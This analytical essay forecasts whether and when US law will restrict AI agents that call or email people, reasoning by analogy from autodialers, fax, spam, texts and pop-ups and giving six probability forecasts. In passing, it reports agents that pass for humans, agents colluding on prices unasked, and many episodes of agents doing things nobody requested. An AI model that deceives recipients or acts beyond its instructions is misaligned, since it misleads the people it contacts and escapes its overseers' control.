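Forecasting by analogy means finding past cases that resemble a new one, seeing how they turned out, and adjusting for the differences. A forecast for AI outreach has to count pop-up advertisements, which Congress never restricted, as well as the dialers, faxes, spam and texts that it did restrict.

### How to forecast from analogies

People use analogies all the time, but usually just the one that comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a more careful procedure:

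1. Experts list past situations that resemble the new one.
2. They rate how similar each one is.
3. They match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation.
4. Someone else turns the answers into a forecast.

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, and experts using the procedure were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. Eight conflicts is a small test, and people with direct experience may have done better because they knew more.

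Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used an AI model to score the written reasons behind 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters who relied on the details of the case at hand (the "inside view") tended to be less accurate. No analytical habit, including the use of analogies and base rates (the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome), was associated with lower accuracy. Of the explanations, 19% used statistical reasoning and 77% told a causal story. These correlations don't show that a poor forecaster would improve by switching to base rates.

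The usual alternative is to extend a trend, but the autodialer record gives reason for caution. Baer told California regulators in 1978 that, according to industry sources, Americans got more than 7 million sales calls each business day and the number was growing by over 15% a year. At 15%, the total would have reached 43 million by 1991, but the House committee's figure for that year was 18 million.

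Five channels are a small sample for an analogy, and three of them fall under the same federal act. Even a larger sample could not prove a conclusion by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes most such arguments as inductive, meaning they support a conclusion only to some degree.

Another objection is that forecasters can choose analogies to fit the conclusion they want. Green and Armstrong drew this criticism when they compared alarm over global warming with 26 earlier alarms. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two cases he knew and disputed much of the coding. For radon in homes, the coding implied that the gas prevents cancer. One of Gelman's readers noticed that none of the 26 alarms was scored as an accurate forecast. Forecasts about AI agents face the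 same danger because there is no agreed list of technologies that let strangers interrupt people. Publishing the cases and showing how the forecast changes when one is removed would partly address this.

### How AI agents differ from autodialers

| Feature | Autodialers | AI agents | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.4 cents a call per $1,000 of machine price, plus telephone charges | 7.5 cents for a one-minute call, much less for an email | More growth in writing than in calls |
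| Traceability | Early callers needed a business telephone line | Anyone can run an agent from a new account or web domain | Weaker enforcement, more demand for identification |
| Channel | A ringing telephone interrupts | Email and comments can wait | Fewer complaints per message, so a later and milder law |
| Existing law | None in 1976 | The TCPA covers AI voices, and spam law allows cold email | Faster action on voices, less pressure for new laws |
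| Gatekeepers | Telephone companies connected almost every call | Email providers and platforms can refuse messages | Private blocking before law |
| Conversation | A recording could not answer | An agent can answer and pass for a person | Disclosure rules more likely than bans |
| Agents acting for recipients | Answering machines | Software that screens calls and sorts mail | Fewer complaints, so a later law, but perhaps more attempts |
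| Political setting | Few businesses defended the machines in 1978 | The FCC is loosening call rules while Congress considers bills on AI agents | New FCC rule less likely before 2029, act of Congress somewhat more likely |

Several of these features make a new federal law less likely because they solve part of the problem without one. Congress had no such alternative for autodialers. Telephone companies earned money from each call they connected, while email providers pay to store spam and lose customers if too much gets through.

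Software that acts for the recipient is the feature with the least precedent. Suppose an AI caller must make one sale in every 270 calls to break even, and screening software rejects nine calls in ten. The caller then needs one sale for every 27 people it reaches. In practice it would need somewhat fewer sales, because a rejected call takes less than a minute and costs less than one that gets through. Some callers would give up. Others would place ten times as many calls, and most of the people they tried to reach would not know about the attempts.

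Such software could also help people enforce the law by logging each illegal call, looking up the company and filling in the small-claims form. That could bring claims closer to one in about 3,100 calls, the rate that would cancel a company's gain from hiding its use of AI, though only against companies that people can find.

The political setting changed again in November. Gayed (2026) reported in an investment newsletter, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, that the FCC had adopted its September draft on narrower opt-outs, effective November 25. The agency is also seeking comments on more changes, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. A new FCC majority could change direction after the current president's term ends in January 2029.

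### Six forecasts

Each forecast has a deadline and a test that an outside reader could apply. The probabilities are judgments based on calculations, often with rough inputs.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule on AI outreach | December 31, 2029 | Congress passes a law, or the FCC or FTC adopts a final rule, that limits calls or messages, or sets duties for them, because an AI produced them | 30% |
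| Refusal list for AI contact | December 31, 2031 | A US agency opens a list, or adds an option to the Do Not Call list, that lets people refuse AI contact from many senders at once | 3% |
| Mandatory agent identification | December 31, 2030 | Federal law requires AI agents that contact people to carry proof of who operates them | 9% |
| Email providers act before the law | December 31, 2028 | Google, Microsoft or Yahoo publishes a limit on unsolicited mail from AI agents while no federal rule on AI outreach exists | 50% |
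| AI political calls without consent | December 31, 2027 | The FCC lets political groups call cellphones with AI voices without consent | 25% |
| Heavy robocalling continues | Calendar year 2028 | YouMail estimates at least 40 billion robocalls for the year | 90% |

The Brier score, which Karvetski and colleagues used, is one way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If the six probabilities are right, their average score should be about 0.14.

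#### A federal rule on AI outreach

Startups began selling conversational AI callers in about early 2023, so the deadline falls nearly seven years after the first sales. Of five earlier channels, faxes and texts had a federal rule within seven years, dialers and email took longer, and pop-up advertisements never got one.

The raw share of two in five is unreliable because there are so few cases. A standard correction, the rule of succession, estimates the probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* of *n* past cases had the outcome. This adds one imaginary case with the outcome and one without, so a few cases can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. Here it gives (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43%.

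That figure is too high, because nearly four of the seven years have already passed without a federal rule on AI outreach. Faxes and texts both had federal rules by this point, so the better comparison is with dialers, email and pop-ups, which were still unregulated after four years. None of these three got a federal rule in the next three years, so the estimate is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%.

The forecast then needs adjusting for the differences between the cases, which is easiest to do in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

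- **Multiply by 2** because the FCC can act without Congress, at least on AI voices, and has had a proposal on file since 2024. The agency used existing law in the same way to cover texts within two years.
- **Multiply by 1.5** because companies that face different disclosure rules in different states have a reason to want one national rule.
- **Multiply by 0.6** because the present FCC is mostly loosening its rules.

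Together these multiply the odds by 1.8, to 0.45, which is a probability of 31%.

Dropping any one of the three comparison cases raises the starting estimate to 1 in 4 and the final one to 38%. The starting date for faxes matters more. If fax advertising began in 1985 rather than 1988, faxes become a fourth case, since they were still unregulated after four years and got their federal rule just inside seven. The starting estimate becomes (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, and the final one 47%. That 16-point change exceeds the effect of all three adjustments combined. The 30% forecast is therefore the center of a range of perhaps 20% to 45%.

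The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices doesn't count under the test, because it created no new duty.

#### A refusal list

The United States has opened one national list that lets people refuse contact from many companies at once, 27 years after dialers were first sold. Faxes have gone without such a list for 38 years and commercial email for 32. That is one list in 97 years across the three technologies combined, a rate of about 1% a year, or 5% over five years.

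The figure should probably be lower for AI. The Do Not Call list already covers an AI agent's sales calls, so a new list would mostly add political and charity calls, which lawmakers and courts have treated leniently. A list of email addresses would face the objection the FTC raised in 2004, that spammers would use it to find real people.

#### Mandatory identification

Three recent proposals in Congress touch on identifying agents. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Representative Laurel Lee introduced in July, would require automated web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose. Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026) reports that the FTC could fine violators.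 The Stop Rogue AI Act would set standards for identifying and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

Lee's bill protects websites and the Stop Rogue AI Act protects networks, so neither would obviously help someone who gets an email from an unknown agent. Any of the three bills that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Bills are also weak evidence that a law will soon follow, since Congress was considering bills on dialers by 1978 but didn't pass one until 1991.

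If each of the next two Congresses has a one-in-five chance of passing a law on AI agents, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If half of such laws would require identification, and half of those would cover messages to people, the chance of a law that does both is 9%. The older record also suggests a low chance. Large telephone companies began signing calls 45 years after the first dialers went on sale, and Google began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email 30 years after spam began.

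#### Email providers

Platforms have generally acted ahead of the law. LinkedIn blocks automated comments and has banned at least one agent. It is unclear whether email providers will do the same.

Email providers have reasons to wait before restricting AI agents. Their spam filters rely on the sender's reputation and on complaints, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Some providers also sell the product they would be restricting. Microsoft, which runs Outlook, describes an autonomous agent that can qualify sales leads at scale, according to The Next Web. But The Next Web also reports in the same article that the reply rate to Belkins's cold emails fell to 0.35% in December 2025, and a provider whose users are ignoring that much mail has a reason to act.

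Each of the three companies has an estimated 35% chance of publishing such a limit by the end of 2028. The chance that at least one does is 73% (1 − 0.65³) if they decide independently and 35% if they all move together. The midpoint is 54%, which falls to about 50% after allowing for a one-in-ten chance that a federal rule comes first.

#### AI political calls without consent

The Club for Growth's petition is still the most direct test of whether the FCC will relax its limits on AI voices. The midterms passed without a reported decision, and campaigns will want an answer before the 2028 primaries. The chance that the FCC grants the petition by the end of 2027 is 25%, assuming a 50% chance that it rules by then and a 50% chance that it says yes if it rules.

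The FCC might well say yes, because it already allows similar calls to landlines. But opponents have organized, and Rouzer asked readers to write to the agency. The FTC changed its mind about recorded calls to customers in 2006, after consumers sent letters.

#### Robocalls in 2028

YouMail counted 48.7 billion robocalls in the twelve months to July 2026. To fall below 40 billion in 2028, the total would have to drop 18% in a little over two years, or about 9.4% a year for two years. The yearly total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion from 2021 to 2025, so it cannot have dropped that much in any one of those years.

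The total includes lawful calls but is a better measure than complaints. In November, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* put illegal robocalls at billions a month, although a federal rule had banned recorded sales calls without signed permission for 17 years. In 1978, Baer expected very few fines because he thought most advertisers would respect a refusal, if only to avoid wasting money. He was largely right about lawful companies in 2003, but his forecast left out callers who never meant to obey.

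The remaining 10% covers a breakthrough in blocking calls at the source, a move by callers to texts and email, or YouMail ceasing to publish its estimates.

### Rival readings of the record

#### Early rules prevent entrenchment

Baer wanted regulators to act before dialers were "well entrenched." David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the general argument in 1980 and called the problem the dilemma of control. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

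The best evidence for this view is that Congress banned fax advertising when few companies depended on it but allowed email advertising once businesses of every size used it. The five state laws of 1978 also came early, but they did little about calls from other states, let alone other countries. Early action kept lawful businesses from relying on a practice but had much less effect on criminals.

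Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma usually ignore his remedies. He recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and that keep other options open. By that standard, private rules such as the curl project's are better than the FCC's, because their makers can correct mistakes quickly. Collingridge also thought that knowledge of similar past decisions could help people avoid big mistakes with a new technology, which is the main reason to consult the autodialer record.

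Timing alone isn't enough to control a technology, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as requirements for control. In 1980 the FCC claimed the authority to regulate sales calls but declined to use it.

#### Early rules age badly

The 1991 definition of an autodialer and California's 2018 bot law support this reading, since neither covers a typical AI caller.

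But the 1991 limit on artificial voices still works, because it depends on what the recipient hears and not on the caller's equipment. The record therefore supports early rules if they cover the contact itself. A rule for messages from "large language models" would probably age as badly as the one about number generators.

#### Existing law is enough

Four British regulators took roughly this position in March 2026, in a joint paper on AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) finds a tension in that paper, which calls existing rules adequate but describes harms unlike any those rules were written for, such as agents that collude on prices without instructions. The objection is fair, though Lewis Silkin is a law firm that advises companies on these risks and so benefits if they seem unsettled.

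The FCC's quick ruling on AI voices supports this reading for American telephone calls. The evidence on written messages is against it, because agents can legally email strangers until told to stop, and texts sent from a list probably fall outside the TCPA's limits on autodialers and artificial voices.

#### Institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also argue that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, is the most neglected defense. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case for gradual transformation at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

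This reading explains the delays better than the others do. The technology for a do-not-call list hardly changed between Florida's list of 1987 and the national one of 2003, but by then states had tried the idea, the FTC had taken it up, and Congress had agreed to pay for it. Call signing still fails on older telephone equipment that companies haven't replaced. Resilience has also worked well, since spam filters helped email users more than spam law did.

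The theory fits senders less well. Callers moved from number generators to lists, and from false numbers to rented ones, faster than any agency could respond. Recipients who controlled their own systems also acted quickly, as the AI Village's one-day ban shows. So it is mainly governments and telephone companies that lag. The theory also doesn't specify how long a delay will be, so it is hard to test against a deadline.

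### Annoyance at outreach and opposition to AI

These forecasts cover only the backlash against unwanted contact. People can also oppose AI for other reasons, such as worry about their jobs or fear of losing control of the technology. People in the 1990 Roper poll disliked sales calls from humans almost as much as those from computers, and the law that followed restricted calls but not computers. There was no wider movement against dialing machines that could have changed that result.

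AI does have such a movement, and it could affect outreach even when its concerns are about something else. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, writes that companies and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody asked for, while governments are mostly "debating, drafting and waiting." If one of those episodes became a disaster, Congress might pass a broad law that included an identification rule, and the 9% forecast would be far too low. Attitudes toward AI in general can also affect outreach in smaller ways. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiments, people wary of AI thought worse of campaigns that used it.

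The reverse could also happen, with annoying calls turning people against AI generally. The autodialer record offers no evidence on this, because hardly anyone in 1978 had an opinion about dialing machines beyond their opinion of the calls.
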